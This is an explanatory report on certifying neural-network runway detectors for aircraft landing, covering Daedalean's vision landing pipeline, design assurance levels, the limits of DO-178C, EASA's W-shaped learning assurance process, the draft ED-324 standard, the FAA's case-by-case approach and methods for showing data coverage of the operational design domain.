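# Certifying neural-network runway detection: data coverage, robustness and explanation to regulators

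## What a runway detector does and why existing certification rules do not fit it

A runway detector is a neural network that locates a runway in a camera image by outputting a box around it, the positions of its corners and edges, or both. Aircraft makers and avionics companies want to use such networks to guide aircraft to a landing, but an aviation authority must first certify that the equipment meets the safety rules. Most of the public record on this question comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both apply software rules meant for programs that engineers write from stated requirements. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from example images, and most of the difficulty in certifying a runway detector comes from that difference.

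### From camera image to landing guidance

The Swiss company Daedalean built a Visual Landing System for small aircraft, which Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe in detail for the FAA. One image passes through it as follows:

1. A forward-facing camera takes a picture of 3000 by 4096 pixels. It takes six a second.
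2. A neural network searches the whole picture and puts a box around each runway. A conventional program, the tracker, links the boxes from one picture to the next, so that one missed detection does not lose the runway.
3. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out an area around it, three times the size of the box, and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels.
4. Another neural network, the runway extractor, turns this crop into six numbers that fix the runway's outline. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet if they went on for ever. Three are angles, and the last is the distance in the image to the threshold, the near end of the runway. The extractor also outputs an estimate of how uncertain the six numbers are.
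5. A geometrical formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway.
6. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, smooths the poses over time. The output is the aircraft's deviation from the glide slope, the straight descent path it should follow.

Balduzzi and colleagues decided not to rely on the runway's four corners alone, although an extractor that found only corners would seem simpler. They did so because trees or weather can hide the corners, and because the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the sidelines, so a small error in one corner causes a large error in height.

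A single camera also cannot distinguish a narrow runway close by from a wide one further away, so the system looks up the runway's true width in a database. When the camera views the runway head-on, the distance is *d = fW/w*, where *W* is the true width, *w* the width in pixels and *f* the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,500 pixels and a runway 30 metres wide, the threshold is about 20 pixels across at two nautical miles (3.7 km), and measuring it one pixel too narrow adds nearly 200 metres to the estimated distance. At 0.3 nautical miles, the same error adds about 4 metres. A wrong width in the database also makes the estimate wrong, however accurate the network is.

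### Why anyone wants one

Large airports guide aircraft down with an Instrument Landing System, a set of radio beams sent from beside the runway, but many small airfields don't have one. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's Acubed unit, argues that aircraft meant to land themselves almost anywhere cannot depend on equipment at every airport. Satellite navigation fills part of the gap, but it suffers outages, and an attacker can jam it or feed it false signals. A camera needs no equipment outside the aircraft and fails for different reasons, so it is attractive as a backup.

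The other motive is to help pilots land, and to land the aircraft when nobody on board can fly it. Balduzzi and colleagues cite EASA figures in which 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. In *Development of an Autoland System for General Aviation Aircraft*, Siegel and Hansman designed an emergency landing system because accidents from engine failure, disorientation or incapacitation are far more frequent in general aviation (roughly, private flying) than in commercial aviation. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) give the loss of an airliner, Helios Airways Flight 522, after its pilots were incapacitated in 2005 as a reason to want an automatic backup.

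For years, engineers wrote the image processing by hand. Acubed argues that hand-written rules for detecting a runway are too brittle in uncontrolled surroundings.

The Daedalean design falls some way short of these aims. It covers hard-surfaced, marked runways by day, at distances of 2 to 0.3 nautical miles, with visibility of at least 4 km and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Radio beams are most useful in fog, which is outside this camera system's limits. The range of conditions a system is designed for is its operational design domain (ODD), and any claim about a runway detector's safety holds only inside it.

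### How the severity of a failure sets the level of proof

Certification begins with a hazard assessment. Engineers list what each part of the system does, how it can fail and what each failure would cause. The worst consequence sets the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The scale runs from level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to level E, for failures with no effect on safety (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, 2017). Hazardous failures fall under level B, major ones under C and minor ones under D.

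The same network can be assigned very different levels depending on its use. Balduzzi and colleagues assessed the Daedalean system twice, once as an aid to a pilot who can see the runway and once as the guidance for an aircraft with no pilot. The second was only an example, since full autonomy was outside the scope of their project.

| Failure | Pilot watching | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection stops, no warning | Minor | Minor |
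| Guidance stops, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Internal monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |

Wrong guidance is more dangerous than no guidance. A pilot would notice the error by looking out of the window, but an autopilot could follow it into the ground. The guidance function therefore moves from level C to level A when an autopilot uses it. Finding the runway stays at level D because the aircraft still has another way to land if detection fails.

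Other engineers have chosen different levels. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) includes an illustrative hazard table that puts a missed runway at level C and allows it once in 10,000 approaches, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Paul and colleagues assumed level A for a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, even with a human able to override it. The level for runway detection depends on the aircraft and on who or what would catch a mistake.

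### How DO-178C builds confidence in software

For software, the evidence comes from a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists its contents as objectives, activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a developer who follows the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

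Much of the standard amounts to a chain with four links. To illustrate, suppose a requirement reads: "The system shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up."

- **Requirements.** Engineers refine the sentence until a programmer can write code from it, here two comparisons and a command to sound the horn.
- **Traceability.** Every requirement points to the lines of code that carry it out, and every line points back to a requirement. Durand and colleagues give the purpose: to show that the code fulfils each requirement and that nothing extraneous is in it.
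- **Requirements-based tests.** Testers work from the sentence, not from the code. They try 400 feet with the gear up, 400 feet with it down, and 600 feet with it up.
- **Structural coverage.** A tool records which parts of the code ran during those tests. The aim, as *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) puts it, is to show that the tests are adequate or to supply the data for improving them.

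Suppose a programmer left in an old branch that silences the horn above a certain speed. No requirement mentions speed, so no test reaches the branch, and the coverage report lists the branch's lines as never run. Somebody then has to add the missing requirement or delete the code.

### Where the chain weakens for a trained network

The top-level requirement for a runway detector is easy to write. One of the sample requirements in Balduzzi and colleagues is that the network shall output the geometry of a runway within the image. The next level of detail is harder, because a programmer would need to know what a runway looks like. "A pale strip with parallel sides" includes roads and taxiways and excludes dark asphalt runways. Nobody has a wording that works, which is why developers use a neural network. The more detailed requirements in Balduzzi and colleagues instead specify the conditions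 in which the network must identify runways, such as when the image's brightness is between 30 and 140 on the system's scale or when the runway is between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away. The network learns what a runway looks like from example images. Similarly, the low-level requirement in Paul and colleagues specifies the variations that the training data must include.

Traceability is a bigger problem, because no engineer chose the network's weights to meet a requirement. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network computes. Daedalean's extractor averages four networks of about 2.25 million weights each, or about nine million in total. An inspector could read all the code that processes these weights and learn almost nothing about how the system detects runways. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023)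 points out that the weights matter at least as much as the code.

Engineers can still derive tests from the requirements, but each test proves less. In the gear warning, a single comparison decides what happens at 500 feet, so a test on either side of that threshold represents a whole range of altitudes. A network has no such visible threshold, and Durand and colleagues list large output changes from small input changes as a major failure mode. A correct answer on one image therefore does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one.

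Structural coverage loses nearly all its value. Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The code is a loop that performs this sum for every unit, whatever the picture shows. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The test image need not show a runway, and an untrained network with random weights would get the same coverage as a trained one. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which works through the level C objectives for a network that reads airport signs, leaves structural coverage of the network out of its scope as "not representative".

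Some existing certification rules fit a runway detector. The developer freezes the network's weights before flight, so the same image gives the same output every time. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes neural networks as non-deterministic, which is misleading for this kind. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, and Balduzzi and colleagues would develop it under DO-178C, with requirements such as completing each calculation within 5 milliseconds. They also found that the standard's rules on configuration management and quality assurance carry over directly. The existing rules fall short on the weights and the data behind them. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a standards committee's review of whether existing standards suit machine learning, concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their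 own, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Regulators have since begun to write rules for the weights and data, under the name learning assurance.

### Data in place of requirements

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assurance for a network in practice often consists only of measuring its performance on images held back from training. How useful that measurement is depends on how the developer split the images into training and test sets.

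The training set is the labelled images from which an algorithm adjusts the weights, step by step, to reduce the error. Developers use a validation set to compare versions of the network and choose one. After enough rounds of choosing, the chosen version is fitted to the validation images too, so a fair measurement needs a test set that the developers have not used. Durand and colleagues would give the test set to a separate quality or certification team. The extractor's development used over 200,000 labelled real images. At roughly 20 seconds each, labelling them took more than 1,100 hours, and the project went without a proper test set, partly because of the cost.

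A network generalises if it performs about as well on new images as on its training images. Overfitting, in which the network in effect memorises its training images, prevents this. How well a runway detector appears to generalise depends on how much the new images differ from the training images. A camera taking six pictures a second produces near-copies, so an image picked at random for validation may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also held back whole approaches, and then whole runways, from training. Only the test on held-back runways indicates how the network would perform at an airport it had never been trained on.

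Testing on a held-back set does not show how the network will handle an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those it was trained on. The extractor cannot output "no runway", so it produces six numbers even when given a crop of a motorway. On one flight, the Daedalean system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which from the air resembled a runway and its two ends.

### What varies in a runway image

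The images have to reflect everything that changes the look of a runway within the ODD. The main sources of variation are:

- **The runway:** length and width, asphalt or concrete, worn or fresh paint, and the type of markings, which differ between runways with and without instrument approaches.
- **The surroundings:** desert, forest, town or water, trees that hide a corner, and taxiways or parallel runways that resemble the target.
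- **The viewpoint:** distance, height, sideways offset, and the aircraft's pitch, roll and heading.
- **The light:** the sun's height and direction, glare, shadows, dusk, and at night the runway lights, which may be on or off.
- **The weather and season:** haze, rain, cloud, and snow that covers the markings.
- **The camera:** exposure, focus and dirt on the lens. Daedalean's test camera had a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond limit on exposure, so at dusk its pictures were darker than what the people on board could see.

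If ten factors can each take five settings, there are nearly ten million combinations, far more than anyone can photograph from an aircraft. Leaving even one setting out of the training data can greatly increase a network's error. Paul and colleagues used a small network trained on simulated afternoon images of one runway to estimate the aircraft's offset and heading. Its mean squared error was 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on images of the same runway at night.

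## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Neither EASA nor the FAA has adopted certification rules specifically for neural networks on aircraft. EASA has published guidance and a first set of proposed rules, built around a process it calls learning assurance. The FAA works out with each applicant what evidence is needed. A joint industry committee, in which both authorities take part, is drafting a common standard but had not published it by early December 2026. Anyone who wants to certify a runway detector now has to negotiate what to show, mostly from non-binding documents.

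### The W-shaped process

EASA, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, defines learning assurance as all the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust.

EASA and Daedalean developed the process together in two reports titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020 and 2021). The 2020 report used a visual landing system as its example, so EASA considered runway detection from the beginning.

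Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Down the left side, engineers refine the requirements into code. Up the right side, tests check the code, then the equipment and then the whole system against the requirements at the same height. EASA added a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. The developer of a runway detector would go through it roughly as follows:

1. Requirements. Engineers work out which of the system's requirements the network has to meet, and they define the ODD. The result might be a maximum error in pixels for each runway corner, a maximum rate of missed runways, and the distances, light and runway types for which both figures hold.
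2. Data management. The team writes requirements for the images as well as for the network, then collects, labels and splits the images. The evidence includes checks on the corner labels and a record of which runways went into which set. EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08 deal with data quality, including whether the images cover the ODD.
3. Learning management. Before training starts, the team chooses the network's architecture, the error that training will reduce and the measures of performance, and gives reasons for each. It might have to justify, for example, treating an error at the far end of the runway as no less serious than one at the threshold.
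4. Training. This step produces the weights, together with a record that ties them to one dataset and one set of training settings. If the detector later mistakes a taxiway for a runway, an investigator can look up how many taxiways its training images contained.
5. Verification of learning. The team tests the trained network on images it has not used before and reports the errors, for instance by distance, light and runway. Objective LM-04 also calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network could do on new images. Robustness tests belong here too.
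6. Implementation. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training. They may round the weights to fewer digits, for example. Under objective LM-06 they must document each change and show that it does not make the network worse.
7. Verification of the deployed model. The team runs the test images again on the aircraft's hardware and compares the outputs with those of the original network. It also measures how long each calculation takes.
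8. Independent data and learning verification. People who did not develop the network check the data and the learning steps again, including whether the test images really stayed separate from the training images. Engineers then return to the conventional process and test the whole system against its requirements.

Small losses of accuracy during implementation can cause large errors. At two nautical miles, measuring the threshold of a 30-metre-wide runway half a pixel too narrow adds more than 90 metres to the estimated distance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to compare the converted network with the trained one after putting it into the system, because they cannot check it by testing each piece of software separately.

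EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training computers and tools and to concentrate on the finished, frozen model. A developer who wants to argue that the training process reliably produces a safe model must also qualify the tools, which means proving that they work correctly (objective LM-03). If a manufacturer replaces the processor that runs the detector, it must analyse which objectives the change affects and assess those again.

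Developers choose the performance measures themselves. EASA has not said how many pixels of error are acceptable for a runway corner, so the figure has to come from the safety assessment. Two companies could therefore complete every step of the W-shaped process and end up with detectors of quite different accuracy.

### What weight EASA's guidance carries

EASA set out the process in a series of concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered only AI that assists people. Issue 2, from March 2024, added AI that works in a team with people. About 14 of its 283 pages apply part of the guidance to the Daedalean landing system.

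EASA states in Issue 2 that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Following it does not guarantee approval. Until binding rules and official means of compliance exist, the paper is meant to give applicants early notice of what EASA is likely to expect.

The paper's objectives are only advice to the industry at large, but they can become requirements for an individual applicant. EASA can refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and an applicant will handle a particular problem in a certification project. It can also impose a special condition, a requirement for a product that existing rules were not designed to cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already worked this way with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers.

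### Which runway detectors the guidance covers

EASA sorts AI systems into levels according to how work is divided between the system and people. EASA (2026) gave the current levels in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors. The examples in the right-hand column below do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example with runway images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded landing images after the flight |
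| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Draws the runway's outline on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Guides the autopilot while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands the aircraft after the pilot has lost consciousness |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if the pilot could not notice a wrong output, as in thick cloud.

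EASA's Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and the agency has said that it will at first accept only applications in which no item containing machine learning is at assurance level A or B. The network must be trained on labelled examples before the flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this caution to the lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to assure a network. Developers cannot avoid these limits by describing the network as a small part of a larger system, because EASA does not allow less rigour on those grounds.

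Balduzzi and colleagues assessed two uses of the Daedalean system. Under its current limits, EASA will consider the guidance function with a pilot watching (level C), but not yet with no pilot (level A). An automatic landing after the pilot has collapsed is therefore outside EASA's current guidance on both scales.

EASA has begun to address part of this gap. On 3 June 2026, it published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic). In its announcement, EASA (2026) noted that Level 3 includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and in early December EASA still listed the document as "Proposed". Issue 2 remains the latest finished version.

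### The AI Act and the proposed rules

The pressure to turn guidance into rules comes partly from outside aviation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data, human oversight and robustness. These apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. Aviation authorities stay in charge of certification.

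The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and kept this arrangement. The European Union's *Regulation 2026 1744* (2026) describes its change for aviation as a technical correction. The Commission's duty now extends to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law, listed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The amendment also postponed the obligations for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. For aircraft, the requirements take effect only through aviation rules, so the deadline for runway detectors is the date those rules apply, not 2 August 2028.

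A runway detector would probably count as a safety component under the amended Act, because wrong landing guidance can put health or safety at risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that lawmakers narrowed the definition to exclude features that only assist users or improve performance, if their failure poses no such risk.

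EASA is writing the aviation rules under a rulemaking task called RMT.0742. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divides the work into four parts:

- a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act
- means of compliance and guidance to go with that framework
- changes to the rules of each area of aviation that Article 108 covers
- changes in other areas, such as aerodromes.

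On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or work with them. Ethics is relevant to runway detection through at least one practical concern, the risk that people lose skills. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, includes this risk among its topics. A pilot who always follows the detector's guidance may get worse at judging an approach by eye.

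A second proposal is to fit the general framework to each area of aviation, and for a runway detector it will matter more than the first. Aircraft and their equipment are certified under the EU regulation on initial airworthiness, which is on EASA's list of regulations to amend. Until EASA amends that regulation, it is not settled how a general specification for AI applies to the certification of a landing system.

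AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the first consultation would last three months, but comments closed in March 2026. In the latest account of its progress, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) wrote on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system showed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. At that point, the second proposal was still to come, and NPA 2025-07 was a draft with no legal force whose wording could still change.

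### The joint standard

The European and US aviation authorities both accept DO-178C for conventional software, so a company can prepare one set of evidence for both. Since 2019, a committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It applies only to models that learned from labelled data and do not change in service. The highest level it allows is C, so a developer whose hazard assessment gives a higher level cannot use it. The committee left human factors and information security to separate work.

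Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The developer treats these as a single unit for assurance. In the Daedalean system, the constituent would include the runway extractor and the code that crops and rescales the image before it reaches the extractor. If that code cropped the wrong area, the six output numbers would be wrong even if the extractor's weights were perfect. The Kalman filter could remain ordinary software outside the constituent.

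The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the constituent as a level between the whole system and its individual items of hardware and software. The committee could then leave the existing standards unchanged, and engineers would still use ARP4754 to develop the system, DO-178C for the software and DO-254 for the electronic hardware. The new standard covers the level between them with a W-shaped process very close to EASA's. In the draft, "validation" means checking that the constituent's requirements are correct and complete, and is unrelated to the validation set of images.

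The committee says it capped the standard at level C to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It had little choice, since its members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The standard therefore leaves out the uses in which a runway detector might save the most lives. EASA intends to revisit its own limit as assurance methods improve, but neither EASA nor the committee has said what evidence would justify a higher limit.

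Publication of ED-324 has slipped. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then opened the draft to public comment for about six weeks from 1 August 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so if the committee meets its new date, developers will have the standard for some months before they have its examples.

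After publication, each authority would still have to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, as both did with DO-178C.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later than EASA, in about 2021 or 2022, and has been slower to write general guidance. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, not certification requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with narrow functions whose failure would do little harm. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA will at first approve only "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design the system must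 remain responsible for it.

Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to record the certification problem and how they have agreed to deal with it.

The best-documented case for a neural network is a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose the function because it was harmless enough for level D. The company submitted a paper describing the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this kind of evidence could satisfy the rules. The network had to meet the normal level of rigour even though it was only one part of the software.

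The case shows that the FAA can approve a means of compliance for a neural network under its existing procedures, but it is weaker evidence about runway detectors. Collins's network replaced a conventional algorithm, which could in principle supply the right answer for any input engineers wanted to test. No such algorithm exists for recognising runways, so people have to label the images. A runway detector that gives guidance is also likely to need a higher level than D, even with a pilot watching.

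The FAA also publishes research reports, including the one by Balduzzi and colleagues. These reports carry a notice that they do not constitute FAA policy, so a developer cannot treat a method as accepted just because it appears in one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends going further than the FAA has, with new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The roadmap allows this only where the FAA finds the existing methods insufficient.

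### Judging the process or the finished model

The main technical disagreement is about what an authority should examine. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 places too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. At meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence for six characteristics. The runway examples here are again illustrations.

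| Characteristic | Meaning | For a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data | Corner error in pixels on labelled images |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its ODD, and outside it | Its answer to a runway, and to a motorway |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average corner error at runways it has never seen |
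| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | How likely the true corner is to lie within a stated margin |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | How far a corner moves when the image darkens slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images from every distance, runway type and light in the ODD |

A good argument for the FAA's position is that a careful process can still produce a poor detector, and passengers' safety depends on the detector. The counterargument is that tests can miss rare failures, which is why aviation has relied on disciplined development for conventional software. But the W-shaped process lacks the decades of service that support DO-178C.

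The committee's slides contain a partial reply. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and say that system-level requirements govern the model's performance and the quality of its data. They also argue that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But if the requirement allows the detector to miss one runway in 10,000 approaches, a "correct" detector can still miss one. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends on the figure in the requirement and on how well the developer can show that the detector meets it, which is close to what the FAA was asking about.

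The FAA's and EASA's demands overlap a good deal. The FAA's data completeness corresponds to part of EASA's data management, the FAA's expected error to EASA's bound on generalisation, and the FAA's sensitivity to EASA's robustness. One test campaign could supply much of the evidence for both. EASA demands a fuller record of how the developer arrived at the model.

EASA has different concerns about ED-324. It needs the standard in time to support its own rulemaking, and it published NPA 2025-07 before the standard existed. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, to address machine learning from end to end, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice.

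### What manufacturers object to

Manufacturers mainly complain that they might have to do the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without a common process, the duplicated effort would raise costs so much that companies would probably not use machine learning at all. They give no figures, and they have an interest in the matter because they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would pay those costs. Their concern is still reasonable. If the authorities disagreed about how to divide images into training and test sets, for example, a company might have to collect and label new images, and the cost of labelling already limited the Daedalean project.

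In response, the authorities promised in a joint statement to make full use of the safety agreement between the US and the EU, under which each can accept the other's findings, and to work together earlier on new technologies. The statement does not set out an agreed method for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues propose joint pilot projects, and want the authorities to publish more detailed issue papers and review items for common uses, so that later applicants know what to expect. On the burden of certification more generally, EASA wrote in its 2026 conference paper that the effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system.

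Bezzecchi and colleagues advise that, until EASA and the FAA agree on requirements, companies build modular machine learning components so that they can meet whichever requirements are stricter. For a runway detector, that means preparing both the records of data and training that EASA asks for and the measurements of the finished network that the FAA asks for.

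## Showing that the data cover the conditions of operation

A test of a runway detector is only informative if the test images reflect the conditions in which the detector will fly. When Balduzzi and colleagues matched DO-178C's objectives to learning assurance, they put an analysis of data coverage where the software standard has structural coverage of the code. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer states the ODD as a list of parameters with ranges, such as a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles.
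2. The developer divides each range into intervals, which turns the ODD into a grid of cells. One cell might be "1.0 to 1.2 nautical miles away, sun 5 to 15 degrees up, runway lights off".
3. A program counts the images in each cell.
4. For each empty cell, the developer collects images, gives a reason why none are needed, or narrows the ODD to leave the cell out.

Data coverage is the share of cells that contain at least a set number of images, which may be one. The developer chooses this number and the parameters and intervals that define the cells, and the result depends heavily on all three.

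### Completeness and representativeness

In slides on MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, EASA (2024) says that a dataset should be complete, meaning that it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative, meaning that its main characteristics have a distribution similar to that in real operation.

A dataset can be complete or representative without being both. Suppose that 2% of approaches head into a low sun, and that a developer uses low-sun images for half of the test set. The set is complete in this respect but not representative. If the detector misses the runway in 1% of ordinary images and 11% of low-sun images, the test gives a miss rate of 6%, whereas the rate in operation would be 1.2%.

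Suppose another developer takes images from 1,000 approaches picked at random from real operation. This set is representative but may not be complete. If standing water covers the threshold on one approach in 2,000, the set has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

Balduzzi and colleagues call representativeness the stronger requirement. This is true with unlimited data, because a large enough random sample will include every condition that occurs. But a random sample of the size developers have can easily miss rare conditions, which may be the dangerous ones.

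One solution is to test on a complete set and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. In the low-sun example, this gives the correct 1.2%. But the developer needs to know the frequency of each condition, such as the 2% for low sun, and for many conditions nobody has measured it.

### What EASA's objectives require

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper divides the work among several objectives. The runway examples are illustrations.

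| Objective | What the developer must do | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD | Distance, sun angle and runway width, with ranges |
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness | At least 50 images in every cell |
| DA-07 | Validate these requirements, with experts reviewing the parameters and ranges | A pilot and a camera engineer check the weather categories |
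| DM-01 | Collect data that match the ODD | Plan flights for missing sun angles |
| DM-06 | Split the data into training, validation and test sets | Keep whole runways for the test set |
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout the process | Count the images in each cell |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate | Check the coverage of the test set separately |

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the parameter space into "hyper-cubes" (the cells described above) and counting the data points in each. It suggests checking representativeness with standard statistical tests. For example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could compare the distribution of altitude in the dataset with the distribution in operation.

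EASA does not say how wide the cells should be or how many images each needs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA also does not specify how to demonstrate the "necessary level" of completeness. The paper notes that engineers in an earlier worked example by EASA and Collins Aerospace judged completeness by looking at a plot of two parameters. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) found that EASA gives developers no format or method for defining an ODD in the first place.

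### What the MLEAP project found

MLEAP was meant to find concrete means of compliance with EASA's objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE, the consultancy Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. They found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. Their aviation examples were speech transcription for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and photographs of aircraft damage. None involved runway images, so the damage photographs are the nearest comparison.

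The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods the project tested could isolate even a few of these factors. Every method gave information that was hard to interpret without expert analysis, and none was good enough to use alone.

In one experiment, the team enlarged the set of damage photographs with altered copies, then used principal component analysis to plot the images in two dimensions. The points became denser, which the team read as better completeness, but they covered a smaller area, which it read as worse representativeness. The team also examined which units in the network responded to the images and found that the altered copies did not change the pattern. It concluded that the network was learning nothing from the copies, which a developer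 who only counted images would have reported as an improvement.

Galibert and colleagues recommend using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing. They describe their work as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. EASA therefore still has no accepted threshold for either property, so applicants have to propose and defend their own.

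### Daedalean's coverage analysis

The most detailed public attempt to show data coverage for a runway detector is still the 2021 study for the FAA, in which Balduzzi and colleagues turned most sources of variation in runway images into parameters. Six describe geometry (sideways deviation, glide slope angle, distance, azimuth, pitch and roll). The rest describe the environment, such as the season, and the location, such as the runway's width.

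Some of these are continuous, like distance, and others are discrete, like season. If there are *m* continuous parameters, each divided into *n* equal intervals, and *p* discrete parameters with |*D*₁|, …, |*D*ₚ| possible values, the number of cells is

*n*ᵐ × |*D*₁| × … × |*D*ₚ|

The coverage ratio is the proportion of these cells that contain at least one image.

The team calculated this ratio only for position. With one interval per parameter, there is a single cell, so coverage is 100%. With ten intervals per parameter, there were 1,000 cells, which implies three parameters. About 700 of the cells contained images, so coverage was about 70%.

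Dividing all six geometry parameters into ten intervals each would give a million cells. The project had a little over 200,000 labelled real images, so they could not have covered much more than 20% of the cells. Coverage would probably have been far lower, because an approach lasts about 90 seconds and yields about 540 images, all along a single path.

The 70% figure is also for the training and validation images combined. EASA wants the test set to cover the ODD, and this project had no test set.

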